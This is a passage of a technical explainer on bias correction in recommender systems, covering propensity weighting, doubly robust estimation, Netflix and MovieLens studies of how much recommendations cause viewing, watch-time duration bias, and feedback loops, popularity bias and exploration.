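| Estimated appeal | 20% | 40% |

A has twice as many clicks as B, so it ranks first on raw counts. But users are four times as likely to notice A, and after correcting for this, B ranks first. The correction reverses the order whenever users are more than twice as likely to notice A.

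To see why the correction works, take a single impression. Let C be 1 if the user clicks and 0 if she doesn't, let p be the probability that she notices the film, and let r be its appeal. The model gives a click the probability p × r. The expected value of the weighted click is therefore

E[C / p] = (p × r) / p = r

The average over many impressions has the same expected value, so the estimate is unbiased, provided that p is correct and not zero. If the analyst uses a wrong value p̂, the expected value is r × p / p̂.

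The same argument works for ratings. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) showed how much this can matter when engineers compare models. They built a complete set of film ratings, so they knew every true rating, and revealed about 5% of it, mostly high ratings. One set of predictions gave five stars to some one-star films, and a second gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. An ordinary average over the revealed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look better, because the sample contained so few one-star films. With inverse propensity weights, the averages matched the true errors.

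To train a model on ratings, engineers can multiply each squared error by the inverse of its propensity. Clicks are harder, because a blank may hide a film that the user would have chosen. Saito and colleagues use this training loss for each pair of user and film:

(C / p) × loss₁ + (1 − C / p) × loss₀

Here p is the probability of exposure, loss₁ is the penalty on the model's prediction if the user wants the film, and loss₀ is the penalty if she doesn't. With p = 0.2, a click gets a weight of 5 on loss₁ and −4 on loss₀. The negative weight corrects for users who want the film but never see it. On average, there are four of them for each user who wants the film and clicks, and each missing click adds one loss₀, so the −4 cancels their total.

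The confidence-weighted method that Hu, Koren and Volinsky proposed for television viewing lacks this correction. Saito and colleagues show that, if all clicks have the same confidence, its training loss is guaranteed to be unbiased only when every user has seen every item.

### Noise, floors and wrong propensities

Weighting magnifies the effect of chance. Ten accidental taps on film B would raise its estimated appeal by five percentage points, while ten on A would add only 1.25. The standard error, the typical size of the random error, is about 1.4 percentage points for A and 4.3 for B, roughly three times as large.

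In this example, the variance (the square of the standard error) is r × (1/p − r) divided by the number of impressions. The service would need almost nine times as many impressions of B as of A to estimate both equally precisely. With 1,000 impressions of each, the 20-point gap is still too large to be due to chance.

More data would reduce the noise but not the bias from a wrong propensity. If users notice film B with probability 0.1 and its appeal is 80%, an analyst who assumes a probability of 0.2 will estimate its appeal at about 40%.

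Users' trust in the top ranks causes another error. Suppose a tenth of the people who notice film A without wanting it click anyway because it is at the top. Its click rate is then 0.8 × (r + 0.1 × (1 − r)) = 0.08 + 0.72r. A click rate of 16% now implies an appeal of only about 11%, but simple weighting would still give 20%. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) proposes affine corrections, which subtract a constant before dividing. Here the correction is (0.16 − 0.08) / 0.72, which gives the 11%.

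A common way to limit the noise is clipping, which replaces any propensity below a chosen floor with the floor. This reduces the noise but brings back some of the original bias. With a floor of 0.3, film B's estimated appeal would fall to 27% and its standard error to 2.9 points. With a floor of 0.5, the estimate would be 16%, below A's 20%, so the two films would again be ranked in the wrong order.

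In simulations in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016), overestimating small propensities did little damage, but underestimating them could be harmful. With few clicks, the uncorrected model beat the one with unclipped weights. With more clicks, the weighted model kept improving, while the uncorrected one hardly changed.

### How platforms estimate propensities

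A platform's software can choose which items to show at random with known probabilities, but the chance that a user notices an item is harder to estimate.

A site can measure how often users notice one place relative to another by swapping items. Suppose it occasionally exchanges its top item with the one in fifth place, and the usual top item gets 200 clicks per 1,000 impressions at the top and 50 in fifth place. Since the item is the same, the position-based model implies that users notice the fifth place a quarter as often as the first. Such ratios are enough to rank items by appeal, but to estimate that film A's appeal is 20%, the site would also need to know how often people notice the top place.

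For seven days, Joachims and colleagues swapped the top result on a search engine for scientific articles with one from a random place among the first 21. The estimated chance of noticing a result fell further down the list, to about 12% of the chance for the top result. Such swaps make the results slightly worse for users, so researchers also look for variation that already exists in the logs. For example, when a company tests two ranking models side by side, the same item often appears in different places.

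The alternative is to estimate noticing and appeal together by fitting a click model to ordinary logs. This can fail if items never change position. Suppose an item always appears fifth and gets clicks on 5% of impressions. Users may notice it 25% of the time and choose it in 20% of those cases, or notice it 50% of the time and choose it in 10% of those cases. Both would produce the same click rate, so more clicks on that item wouldn't help distinguish them.

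*Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) studied this problem in simulations. Models that gave each item its own appeal could estimate position bias only if items changed places. Models that predicted appeal from an item's features didn't need those changes if their assumptions were correct. If the assumptions were wrong, the estimates got worse as the original ranking became less random, and a ranking is least random when a platform always shows its best guess first.

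Position bias is harder to estimate on screens with rows, carousels and large pictures, because the items have no single order from top to bottom. In *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data*, Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh (2025) propose applying large language models to the logs to estimate the bias in such layouts. People also differ in how far they scroll, but according to *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025), the standard corrections assume an "average" user.

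When there is no record of impressions, researchers sometimes use popularity to estimate exposure. Saito and colleagues estimated an item's propensity (its chance of being shown) as the square root of its clicks divided by those of the most-clicked item, so an item with a quarter as many clicks got a propensity of 0.5. But an item can have many clicks because people like it, in which case this rule overestimates its exposure and corrects too much. *Unbiased Collaborative Filtering with Fair Sampling* (2025) argues that propensity methods leave some popularity bias (recommending popular items too often) because they cannot estimate propensities accurately.

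A hidden cause of both exposure and liking is harder to deal with. Schnabel and colleagues give the example of a friend's recommendation, which may make a user more likely to watch a film and, if the friend knows the user's taste, more likely to enjoy it. A model without data on the friend's recommendation will get the propensity wrong for just the people who like the film most.

### Doubly robust estimation

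Instead of weighting the recorded ratings, an analyst could train a model to predict every missing rating and average the predictions. This avoids large weights, but any systematic error in the predictions carries over into the result. Doubly robust estimation combines the two approaches. It starts with the prediction for every pair and uses the recorded ratings to correct it:

estimate = average over all pairs of [ r̂ + O × (r − r̂) / p̂ ]

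Here r is the true rating, r̂ is the predicted rating, and O is 1 if the platform has the rating and 0 otherwise. The weight 1 / p̂ now applies only to the prediction's error, which is usually smaller than the rating, so the estimate tends to be less noisy.

In the earlier example, 200 fans would give a film five stars and 800 other people would give it two. Suppose a model predicts four stars for the fans and three for the others, an average of 3.2. Its predictions are one star too low for the 100 recorded fives, which have a weight of 2 and so add 200 stars. They are one star too high for the 80 recorded twos, which have a weight of 10 and so subtract 800. The net correction of −600 stars, spread over 1,000 people, lowers the estimate by 0.6 to the true average of 2.6.

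The expected error for each pair is

(r̂ − r) × (1 − p / p̂)

This is zero if either the prediction or the propensity is correct, which is why the method is called doubly robust. If both are wrong, the errors multiply. Suppose the analyst thinks the 800 people submit ratings with probability 0.2, when the true figure is 0.1. Inverse propensity weighting alone then gives 1.8, and the doubly robust estimate is 3.0, so the error falls from 0.8 to 0.4. But if the analyst's propensity is less than half the true one, the second factor is greater than 1 in absolute value, and the correction makes the estimate worse than the prediction alone.

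When a user doesn't click on an item, the platform doesn't know whether they noticed it, so O is unknown. If we replace O with its expected value, the prediction cancels out of the formula, leaving only the ordinary weighted click, C / p̂. The simple version therefore works for ratings, or for correcting for which items were shown if the platform logs its impressions, but correcting for position needs a more elaborate version.

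Schnabel and colleagues mentioned doubly robust estimation in 2016 as a promising next step for recommender systems. Many variants now exist, and *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) includes 13 of them among its comparison methods.

### The original experiments

Joachims and colleagues tested their method on live users of the scientific search engine. They trained two ranking models on the same 21 days of clicks, one with propensity weights and one without. They mixed the two models' results into one list and recorded which model's results attracted more clicks. The weighted model won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102, a difference too large to attribute to chance. It also beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking by 87 to 48. This is good evidence that the correction can help real users, although it comes from a few hundred queries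 on a specialised site.

For ratings, Schnabel and colleagues used the LaunchCast data, which researchers call Yahoo R3, and a new dataset called Coat. For Coat, they asked 290 online workers to look for a coat in a simulated shop, then rate 24 coats they had explored and 16 chosen at random. With both datasets, they trained models on ratings of items people had chosen themselves and tested them on ratings of random items. Propensity weights reduced the mean squared error by 48% on the Yahoo data (from 1.89 to 0.99) and by 9% on Coat (from 1.20 to 1.09).

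The contrast may be partly due to how the team estimated the propensities. For Yahoo, they set aside 5% of the random ratings for this, which gave the corrected model information about unselected songs that the uncorrected one lacked. For Coat, they used only the characteristics of the shoppers and coats. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* doesn't let any method use random ratings this way, to keep its comparisons fair.

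Saito and colleagues turned the Yahoo ratings into artificial clicks by counting four or five stars as relevant. Their clipped method scored 20% higher on a measure of the top five songs than an earlier method that models exposure. However, for the less popular half of the songs, the earlier method was better at choosing the single top recommendation. The team suspect that their popularity-based propensities caused this weaker result.

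### Baidu's search logs

Much of the other early evidence came from simulated clicks. Researchers took items that experts had judged, generated clicks from a position-based model, and corrected them with the same kind of model. Such a test can show that the mathematics works, but not whether the model describes how people click. Baidu, the Chinese search company, made a harder test possible by releasing more than 1.2 billion search sessions, with expert judgements for about 7,000 queries.

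The researchers who released the data found that models trained with four standard corrections did no better overall than a model trained on raw clicks. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, identified flaws in that experiment, including its use of position-bias estimates from a software library instead of from Baidu's own logs. They cleaned the data, estimated the bias in four ways that gave similar results, and repeated the comparison.

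The corrections reliably improved the prediction of clicks, but they did not reliably improve the ranking according to the experts. These are the scores for language models that Hager and colleagues trained from scratch, on a measure that rewards putting relevant results near the top:

| How the model learned from clicks | No correction | Propensity weights | Another correction |
|---|---|---|---|
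| Each result separately | 7.25 | 6.30 | 7.46 |
| All results on the page together | 8.48 | 7.45 | 7.80 |

A random order scores about 6.69, so the weighted model in the first row did worse than chance. The best model used no correction. It learned from whole pages of results with a formula like the logit choice model, and changing the formula made more difference than any correction. Corrections had milder effects in smaller models that re-ranked results, where some brought small gains and others did harm. A standard word-matching formula beat every model trained on clicks.

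Position bias was clearly present in the logs, so its absence cannot explain the failure. The estimates of its size may still have been wrong, because Baidu moved results between positions for its own reasons, and the estimation methods could share the resulting error.

The test itself may also partly explain these results. The models learned from clicks on the top ten results, while the experts judged documents from the top thousand, many of which users would rarely or never have seen. Experts may disagree with users about what is relevant. If so, a correction could bring a ranking closer to what users want and still get a lower score. The results make it hard to assume that a correction that works in simulation will work on a real platform, but they don't show that it would fail with Baidu's users.

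### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have more recently looked for better ways to judge the corrections, and the most convincing is to test them on items that a platform showed at random. *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025) trained models on ordinary logs from KuaiRand, a public data set from Kuaishou, and tested them on videos that the app had shown at random. Its method adds hypothetical exposures to the training data instead of reweighting the clicks, and it gave better recommendations than the alternatives in this test. The result is more informative than success on ordinary logs, but it is still an offline result.

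Showing users random items is expensive, so some researchers imitate random exposure when they build test sets. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) evaluates methods, including clipped propensity weighting, on test sets in which every item appears equally often. This removes the advantage of popular items, but a test set drawn from ordinary logs still contains only the users who found and chose each item. A rarely shown film may look excellent because only its keenest fans looked for it.

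On the Coat data, *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) found a large gap between test results on items users chose to rate and on items picked at random. Filtering sessions can add further bias. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) used Baidu's logs but removed sessions without a click among the top ten results. Hager and colleagues kept such sessions because models need them to predict click probabilities correctly, and more than half of the sessions in their sample had no clicks.

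Corrections may also need some random data for training. *Invariant debiasing learning for recommendation via biased imputation* (2024) reports that methods trained without such data perform poorly and unstably. The evidence for newer estimation methods on live traffic is still incomplete. Petrov and colleagues found improvements offline but had not yet run their planned live experiments.

### Items the platform never showed

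Reweighting cannot recover the appeal of an item that the platform never showed. Suppose half of all viewers would choose film C if they noticed it, but the platform has never shown it. Film C has no clicks, and dividing zero by any assumed propensity gives zero, so its estimated appeal is 0% no matter how many clicks the log contains for other films.

The theory excludes this case by assumption. Schnabel and colleagues require a propensity above zero for every user-item pair, as do Saito and colleagues. Joachims and colleagues require this only for relevant items, but a platform cannot know which of the items it has never shown are relevant.

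Real systems routinely break the condition. As *Towards Two-Stage Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2025) notes, if a page has room for K items, items ranked below K get no exposure. The search for candidates removes far more items before ranking begins.

Some variation in the rankings can help. If an item reaches the page on 5% of visits and half of those users notice it, its overall propensity is 0.025, so each click counts 40 times. The resulting estimate is noisy, but it is based on observed clicks. If the item never reaches the page, it gets no clicks, so weighting can't correct for the missing data.

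A model can still guess how people would respond to a film that was never shown, using responses to similar films. These predictions are often useful, and doubly robust estimation uses them when no response was recorded. But they assume that the unseen film resembles the others in the ways that matter, and the platform cannot test this from its log. It has to show the film to somebody, which is the purpose of deliberate exploration.

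## How much viewing on a streaming service is caused by recommendations?

Netflix subscribers watched nearly 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 80% of those hours to recommendations. But this figure describes how people reached what they watched, and they might have watched much of it anyway. A fan who opens the app to watch *Stranger Things* and finds it on the homepage adds to the 80%, even if she would otherwise have searched for it. The consultancy McKinsey attributed 75% of Netflix streaming and 35% of Amazon's sales to recommendations, but the business professor Anuj Kumar called such estimates "hard to believe" (University of Florida, 2018).

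Measuring the effect of a recommendation requires knowing what the same person would have watched without it. Comparing users who received a recommendation with users who didn't is misleading, because the system recommends titles to people who are likely to want them.

Suppose a tenth of a service's users are fans of baking shows. On a given day, a fan has an 11% chance of watching a new baking series if the service doesn't recommend it, and a 20% chance if it does. For everyone else, the chances are 1% and 2%. The service recommends the series only to the fans, so in its log, 20% of the users who got the recommendation watched, compared with 1% of the rest. Of that gap of 19 percentage points, the recommendation caused 9, and the other 10 come from the fans' taste for baking shows.

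### A model with a bonus for being recommended

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, used Netflix's records to separate taste from recommendation. In their model, a user watches one title or nothing each day, and the utility of title j to user i on day t is

uᵢⱼₜ = aᵢₜ · bⱼ + Σᵣ βⱼᵣ sᵢⱼᵣₜ + εᵢⱼₜ

The first term, taste, is the dot product of a user vector and a title vector. A small sequence model computes the user vector from the user's viewing history.

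The second term is the bonus a title gets from being recommended. The variable sᵢⱼᵣₜ is 1 if the title appears in area r of the user's homepage that day and 0 otherwise, and βⱼᵣ is the size of the bonus. The areas are the large "billboard", the top 25 titles (five rows of five) and the top 100 (ten rows of ten). The last term is the logit model's random error, so utility is again inferred from choices.

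Suppose the baking series is the only title on the service. If its utility is −2.1 for a fan and −4.6 for anyone else, the logit formula gives viewing probabilities of about 11% and 1%. A bonus of 0.7 raises them to about 20% and 2%, a gain of nine percentage points for a fan and one point for anyone else.

A recommendation can make a viewer aware of a title, and it can suggest that she would like it. The bonus covers both effects, and the model doesn't separate them. The team also tried a version in which recommendations affect only which titles people consider, but that version did worse in their checks.

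### The data and the main assumption

The team fitted the model to the viewing of about 2 million randomly selected active users in the United States from 18 February to 25 March 2025. These users could choose from about 7,000 titles. A title counted as watched once the user had played it for a set number of minutes, whether she found it on the homepage or by searching. If a user watched several titles in one day, the team picked one at random. They did not treat the "continue watching" row as a recommendation.

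Economists often estimate how much people value products from how they respond to prices, but Netflix subscribers pay a flat fee for the whole catalogue. The study described in Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026) instead used differences in what people were shown. Netflix adds some randomness to its homepages to learn about users' preferences, so two people with the same viewing history may see different titles on the same evening. If the one who is shown a baking series is more likely to watch it, the model counts the difference as an effect of the recommendation.

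This works only if differences in what people see are as good as random once the model has accounted for the user, the title and the day. If Netflix's system uses a sign of interest that the model leaves out, such as a search for cake recipes, the model's estimate of the recommendation's effect will include viewing that the user's taste caused. The friend's advice in the previous section creates the same problem for propensity weights. The team got similar bonuses when they estimated the model on data from experiments that had changed recommendations at random, which is some evidence for the assumption.

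### An experiment with eight million users

The team also used those experiments to check the model's predictions. For five weeks, Netflix randomly assigned users to eight groups of about 1 million each. For each group, the homepage promoted a category, such as unscripted shows, films or titles in a particular language, by showing more titles from that category and fewer of some randomly chosen titles from outside it.

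The team then measured where the lost viewing went. For each title k, they calculated a diversion ratio:

diversion to k = viewing gained by k / viewing lost by the titles shown less often

Suppose the titles that Netflix showed less often lose 1,000 viewings, a film in the promoted category gains 30, and people watch nothing 200 more times. The diversion ratio is 3% (30/1,000) for the film and 20% (200/1,000) for watching nothing.

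Zielnicki and colleagues estimated their model on a control group whose recommendations had not changed, then used it to predict these ratios. They couldn't query Netflix's recommender, so they trained a second model to predict which titles it would show. The predicted and measured ratios had a correlation of 0.86, and the predictions explained 73% of the variation. This is good evidence that the model can predict which titles people substitute for one another and how often they watch nothing instead.

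The check is less informative about the overall size of the effect because it uses the ratio of one change in viewing to another. A model that doubled every change would still predict the right ratios. The similar bonuses from the randomized data are better evidence of size. The experiment's changes were also about as large as those in Netflix's routine tests, so it did not directly test what would happen if Netflix replaced its whole recommender.

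### What other recommenders would do

The model can simulate such a replacement. The team kept the number of recommendations the same and changed how the titles were chosen. They measured engagement as the probability that a user watches anything on a given day, and concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each title's share of viewing. The index is 0.25 if four titles split viewing equally and 1 if everyone watches the same title.

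| Recommender | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% |
| The same most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

A user who now watches something on 100 days would watch on about 96 if the service switched to matrix factorization, 88 if it recommended the most popular titles and 84 if it recommended random ones. These losses are much smaller than the 80% figure might suggest. Even with a homepage full of random titles, people could still search or carry on with a series they had started.

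The 16% measures the value of choosing titles well rather than at random. It excludes the value of showing recommendations in the first place, because random titles in the model still get the bonus for appearing on the homepage.

Some of the figures could be too low. In the simulation, people respond to a random recommendation as readily as to Netflix's current ones. Zielnicki and colleagues expect that users would trust a worse system less, so the real losses would probably be larger. A model of daily choices over 35 days also can't show how many people would eventually cancel their subscriptions.

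The 4% could also be too high as a measure of ten years of progress. The team simulated a basic, untuned version of matrix factorization, which Netflix used about a decade earlier. A well-tuned version might have done better.

The rise in concentration under matrix factorization is surprising because the method gives each user a personal list. If viewing were spread evenly over a set of titles, the index would rise by 37.5% if the set shrank by about 27%. So a personalised recommender can still direct many people to the same titles.

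### Selection, targeting and exposure

Zielnicki and colleagues also used the model to study individual titles. For each one, they compared the chance that a user whom Netflix targets with the title watches it when it is recommended and the chance that an average user watches it when it isn't. They divided the gap into three parts.

Without a recommendation, the average user has a 2% chance of watching the baking series. Fans, who make up a tenth of users, have an 11% chance, and everyone else has a 1% chance. If the service recommended the series to everyone, the average would be 3.8%. A fan who gets the recommendation has a 20% chance, so the gap to explain between that fan and the average user without a recommendation is 18 percentage points.

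| Part of the gap | Calculation for the baking series | Share for the baking series | Share at Netflix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 11 − 2 = 9 points | 50% | 51.3% |
| Exposure | 3.8 − 2 = 1.8 points | 10% | 6.8% |
| Targeting | (20 − 11) − 1.8 = 7.2 points | 40% | 41.9% |

Selection is the part due to differences in taste. Fans would watch the series more than the average user even if nobody recommended it, so the recommendation did not cause this part. Selection is the largest share at Netflix, so simply comparing users with and without a recommendation would greatly exaggerate the recommendation's effect.

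Exposure is the effect of recommending a title to an average user. At Netflix, a recommendation roughly triples that user's chance of watching the title, but exposure accounts for only 6.8% of the gap because the chance is so small to begin with.

Targeting is the extra effect of recommending the title to the people the system picks rather than to average users. A recommendation adds 9 points for a baking fan but 1.8 for an average user, so targeting adds 7.2 points. At Netflix, exposure and targeting together make up 48.7% of the gap, and targeting accounts for about six-sevenths of that.

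The size of each part depends on the recommender. Random recommendations involve no targeting, so exposure explains nearly the whole gap. With matrix factorization, the three parts are roughly equal. Under Netflix's current system, targeting helps moderately popular titles most. The biggest hits appeal to almost everyone, so it matters less who sees them, and the most obscure titles may have too small an audience for the system to find.

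The size of the targeting share depends heavily on the form of the model. The bonus for a given title and place on the page is the same for every user. Fans show a larger response in percentage points because the logit formula turns the same bonus into a larger increase when the starting probability is higher, at least while that probability is below one half. Real fans might respond less if they already know about the series, or more if they pay closer attention to baking shows. Zielnicki and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out such differences and ask readers to interpret the simulations with that in mind.

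Adding up the viewing that individual titles gain from recommendations also overstates the gain for Netflix. Some people who watch the baking series because of a recommendation would otherwise have watched another show on the service. A recommendation can therefore greatly increase one title's audience while adding little to total viewing.

Five of the study's six authors were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth, Aridor, had worked for it as a paid contractor. They treat engagement and diversity as signs of the recommender's value to the firm because both are correlated with customers staying subscribed. They make no precise claim about viewers' welfare, because the effect on welfare would depend on why people watch more.

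### Holding back two months of improvements

Aridor, Chou and colleagues report a randomized experiment on about 8.56 million Netflix subscribers that doesn't depend on a choice model. From February to April 2025, Netflix kept some subscribers on the recommender as it stood at the start, while others got every improvement released over the next 60 days.

The improvements raised hours watched by 0.37% and the number of days people watched something by 0.21%. They shifted both recommendations and viewing from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, which fits the finding on targeting.

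The team note that 0.21% is about a twentieth of the 4% gain over matrix factorization estimated with the choice model. But if Netflix had made equally large gains every two months for ten years, the total would be about 13%. Perhaps improvement was slower in earlier years, or later changes replaced some of the earlier gains. The 4% estimate may also be too low. The experiment can't determine which explanation is right, and it can't measure the total effect of recommendations because both groups had personalised recommendations throughout.

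The extra viewing was not of noticeably higher quality. People with the newer system gave 0.57% more positive ratings in total and watched 1.3% more titles for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if the title was shorter. But the share of their titles that they watched this long fell slightly, probably because the newer system led them to try a few more titles that they were less sure about.

Everyone who wrote this study worked at Netflix, so it is not independent evidence, although random assignment reduces how much their modelling choices could affect the main results.

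### Awareness and information on MovieLens

A recommendation may work just by reminding people that a film exists. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues tested this in *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (2022) with an experiment on MovieLens, a website that recommends films but doesn't show them. Aridor also worked on both Netflix studies, but MovieLens is non-commercial.

For each user, the team took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings. They sorted these into sets of three with similar predictions and randomly put one film from each set into each of three groups:

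- The site neither recommended the control films nor asked about them.
- For the awareness films, surveys showed the title and poster and asked how much the user expected to like the film.
- The recommended films could appear in the same surveys and also among the eight "top picks" on the user's home page.

The main analysis covered 1,006 volunteers over about six months in 2021 and focused on sets in which the site had asked about or recommended at least one film. MovieLens can't observe what people watch, so the analysis used ratings and survey answers. On the stricter measure, users watched 1.2% of the control films. Awareness of a film raised this by 0.2 percentage points, and the recommendation raised it by another 1.8, to 3.2%.

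On this measure, 90% of the effect came from something beyond awareness. That share is uncertain, because when the team instead counted a film as watched whenever a user rated it, awareness added 1.1 points and the recommendation added 1.3. The combined effect varied less, at 2.0 points on the first measure and 2.4 on the second.

The team attributes the effect to the information that recommendations give people. Users were more likely to watch films that they expected to like and felt sure about. Recommending a film made users surer about it if they had been very unsure before. It also raised the chance that they opened the film's detail page by 4.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.2%. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, reports that information mattered most to less experienced users.

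Some of the difference may still come from prominence. Top picks were on the home page, one click away from their trailers and synopses, while users could not click through from films in the survey. The experiment also included only films that the system expected each person to like. Its results therefore can't be compared directly with the exposure share at Netflix, which measures the effect on an average user and includes both awareness and information.

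### Why watch time favours long videos

The outcome in the Netflix choice model is whether somebody watched a title. Many video platforms also predict how long people will watch, so they face the problem with video length that OneRec-V2 is designed to correct.

If viewers watch an average of 90% of a 30-second clip and 10% of a ten-minute video, the clip gets 27 seconds per viewing and the video gets 60. A system that ranks by watch time puts the video first, although most viewers soon give up on it. Even if every viewer finished the clip, it would still rank second, with 30 seconds per viewing.

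Ranking by the share of each video watched would reverse the order, but it has the opposite fault of favouring short videos, which are easier to finish. A dull 30-second clip that people finished would rank above a ten-minute documentary that they watched for six minutes.

*Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) treats a video's length as a confounder, because it affects both how long people watch and which videos the platform shows them. A system that aims for more watch time shows more long videos, which then dominate the data it learns from. Zhan and colleagues wanted to remove this distortion without ignoring that people do spend longer on longer videos.

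Their correction compares each viewing with others of similar length:

1. Sort the videos into groups by length.
2. Replace each watch time with its rank within the group, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Train a model to predict this rank for each user and video.
4. Convert the predicted rank back into seconds, using the watch times in that video's group.

If 27 seconds is longer than 80% of viewings of 30-second clips, the clip gets a rank of 0.8. If 60 seconds is longer than only 30% of viewings of ten-minute videos, the video gets 0.3. The model now learns that this viewer was more interested in the clip.

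In live tests on Kuaishou, Zhan and colleagues found that the method increased viewing, which they credit to more accurate predictions of watch time. Those predictions don't necessarily identify the videos people like best. The method's last step might convert a rank of 0.8 into 27 seconds for a clip and 240 seconds for a ten-minute video. A platform that ranks by predicted seconds would put the long video first, even though the viewer is equally interested in both by this measure.

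Longer titles may also partly explain why hours watched rose more than the number of days with any viewing did in Netflix's test of two months of improvements.

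## What happens when a system learns from choices it has shaped?

Suppose a streaming service has two films, A and B, and 10% of the people who see either one click on it. The service first shows each film 100 times. By chance, A gets 12 clicks and B gets 8. From then on, the service shows everybody the film with the higher click rate so far, and updates that rate after every impression. On average, its records would develop like this:

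| Total impressions of A | A's clicks | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 12% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 102 | 10.2% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 1,002 | 10.02% | 8% |

New impressions dilute the effect of A's lucky start, but B's unlucky start goes uncorrected because the service has stopped showing B. The service will show B again only if A's average falls below 8%, and there is about an 87% chance that this never happens.

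This is a feedback loop, in which recommendations shape choices and those choices train the next recommendations. B's low estimate began as random noise, which more data would normally average out, but here all the new data are about A. If B had instead started with 15 clicks, the service would have kept showing it, and the new data would have corrected the estimate. Films that start badly get no such correction, so the errors that survive are mostly underestimates.

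Viewers lose nothing in this example because the films are equally appealing. But if B's true click rate were 12%, B would still have about a 14% chance of getting eight clicks or fewer in its first 100 impressions, and the service could keep showing the weaker film indefinitely.

### Exploration and its cost

The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing some items in order to learn about them. If both films have a true rate of 10% and the service gives B 5% of the next 10,000 impressions, B will get about 50 more clicks from those 500 impressions. B's estimated rate will rise to about 9.7%, close to the true rate.

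The effect on clicks depends on B's true click rate. If it were 4%, B would get 20 clicks from the 500 impressions, where A would have got about 50, so the service would lose 30 clicks out of roughly 1,000. If it were 12%, B would have about an 85% chance of overtaking A by the end of the period. If it did, the service would gain about 190 clicks in every further 10,000 impressions, even if it still used 5% of them to check on A.

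Bandit algorithms, named after the slot machines that a gambler has to choose between, explore more where the estimates are less certain. After 10,000 impressions, the service can estimate A's click rate to within about 0.6 percentage points, but B's only to within about 5.4 points, so B's true rate could plausibly be as high as 13.4%. One kind of bandit ranks films by the top of their plausible range, so it would try B again. If B kept doing badly, its range would narrow and the algorithm would drop it.

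Exploration is harder on a platform with many items. Giving 100 impressions to each of a million new videos would take 100 million impressions and show only each video's average appeal, not which users like it. Some viewers would also get worse recommendations so that later users could get better ones. But when a platform chooses items at random with known probabilities, it also gets the propensities it needs to correct its other data.

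### Popularity bias

A service that ranked films by total clicks would make things worse. In the table, A ends up with 125 times as many clicks as B, although the two films are equally appealing.

Popularity bias is the tendency to recommend popular items more often than users' preferences warrant. *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, 2021) traces it to both data and algorithms. Some items have far more ratings than others, and an algorithm may pass on this imbalance or intensify it by recommending popular items to people who have no interest in them. Matrix factorization can do this because it penalizes large vector entries. When a film has few recorded clicks, lengthening its vector reduces the model's total error too little to offset the penalty, so the vector stays short and the film's scores stay low for all users.

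More accurate predictions would not remove the problem entirely. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, point out that a ranking can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in visibility. If A's true rate were 10.0% and B's were 9.9%, a service that always showed the film with the higher rate would never show B. Early clicks therefore become valuable to film and video makers. De Pasquale and colleagues say this helps explain why some of them use click farms or bots to simulate interest, and why creators move towards formats that already attract a lot of engagement.

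A recommender can broaden what each person watches while concentrating viewing overall. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) calls this the diversity paradox. Suppose four people each watch a different film, so each film has 25% of viewings. A recommender then leads all four to watch the same hit as well. Each person has now watched two films, but the hit has 50% of all viewings and each of the others has 12.5%.

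Concentration is sometimes justified, since a good film deserves a larger audience than a bad one. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that a feedback loop can bring a high-quality item to more people, and that the challenge is to tell whether an item is popular because of its quality or because of the system. The log in the example isn't enough to tell for A and B, but a few hundred more impressions of B could be enough.

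### Conformity

People can also create a feedback loop by following one another. Many platforms display view counts, likes or average ratings, and users may click on or praise an item because others have. This conformity can make a popular item more popular even if the ranking stays the same.

The best-known test is the Music Lab experiment, which Salganik and co-authors published in 2006. They let visitors to a website listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw no download counts. The researchers randomly divided others among several groups, and these visitors saw only their own group's counts. A real market has only one history, but this design let the researchers observe several histories with the same songs. Different songs became hits in different groups. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) cites the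 experiment as a demonstration that minor social cues can cascade into arbitrary market outcomes.

Exploration alone doesn't correct for conformity. Suppose film A's visible lead over film B raises A's click rate from 10% to 11%. With enough data on both films, the service will correctly conclude that people click on A more often. To learn what people would choose without the influence of others, it would have to hide the counts from some users.

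### A simulated community of 100 users

In an early and influential study of feedback loops, *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users and gave each a fixed true utility for every item. True utility is the actual benefit to the user, which is known here because the researchers assigned it. In each round, ten new items appeared and every user consumed exactly one item, never the same one twice.

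The simulated users chose the item with the highest value of

n^(−0.8) × (the part of the item's utility that the user knows in advance)

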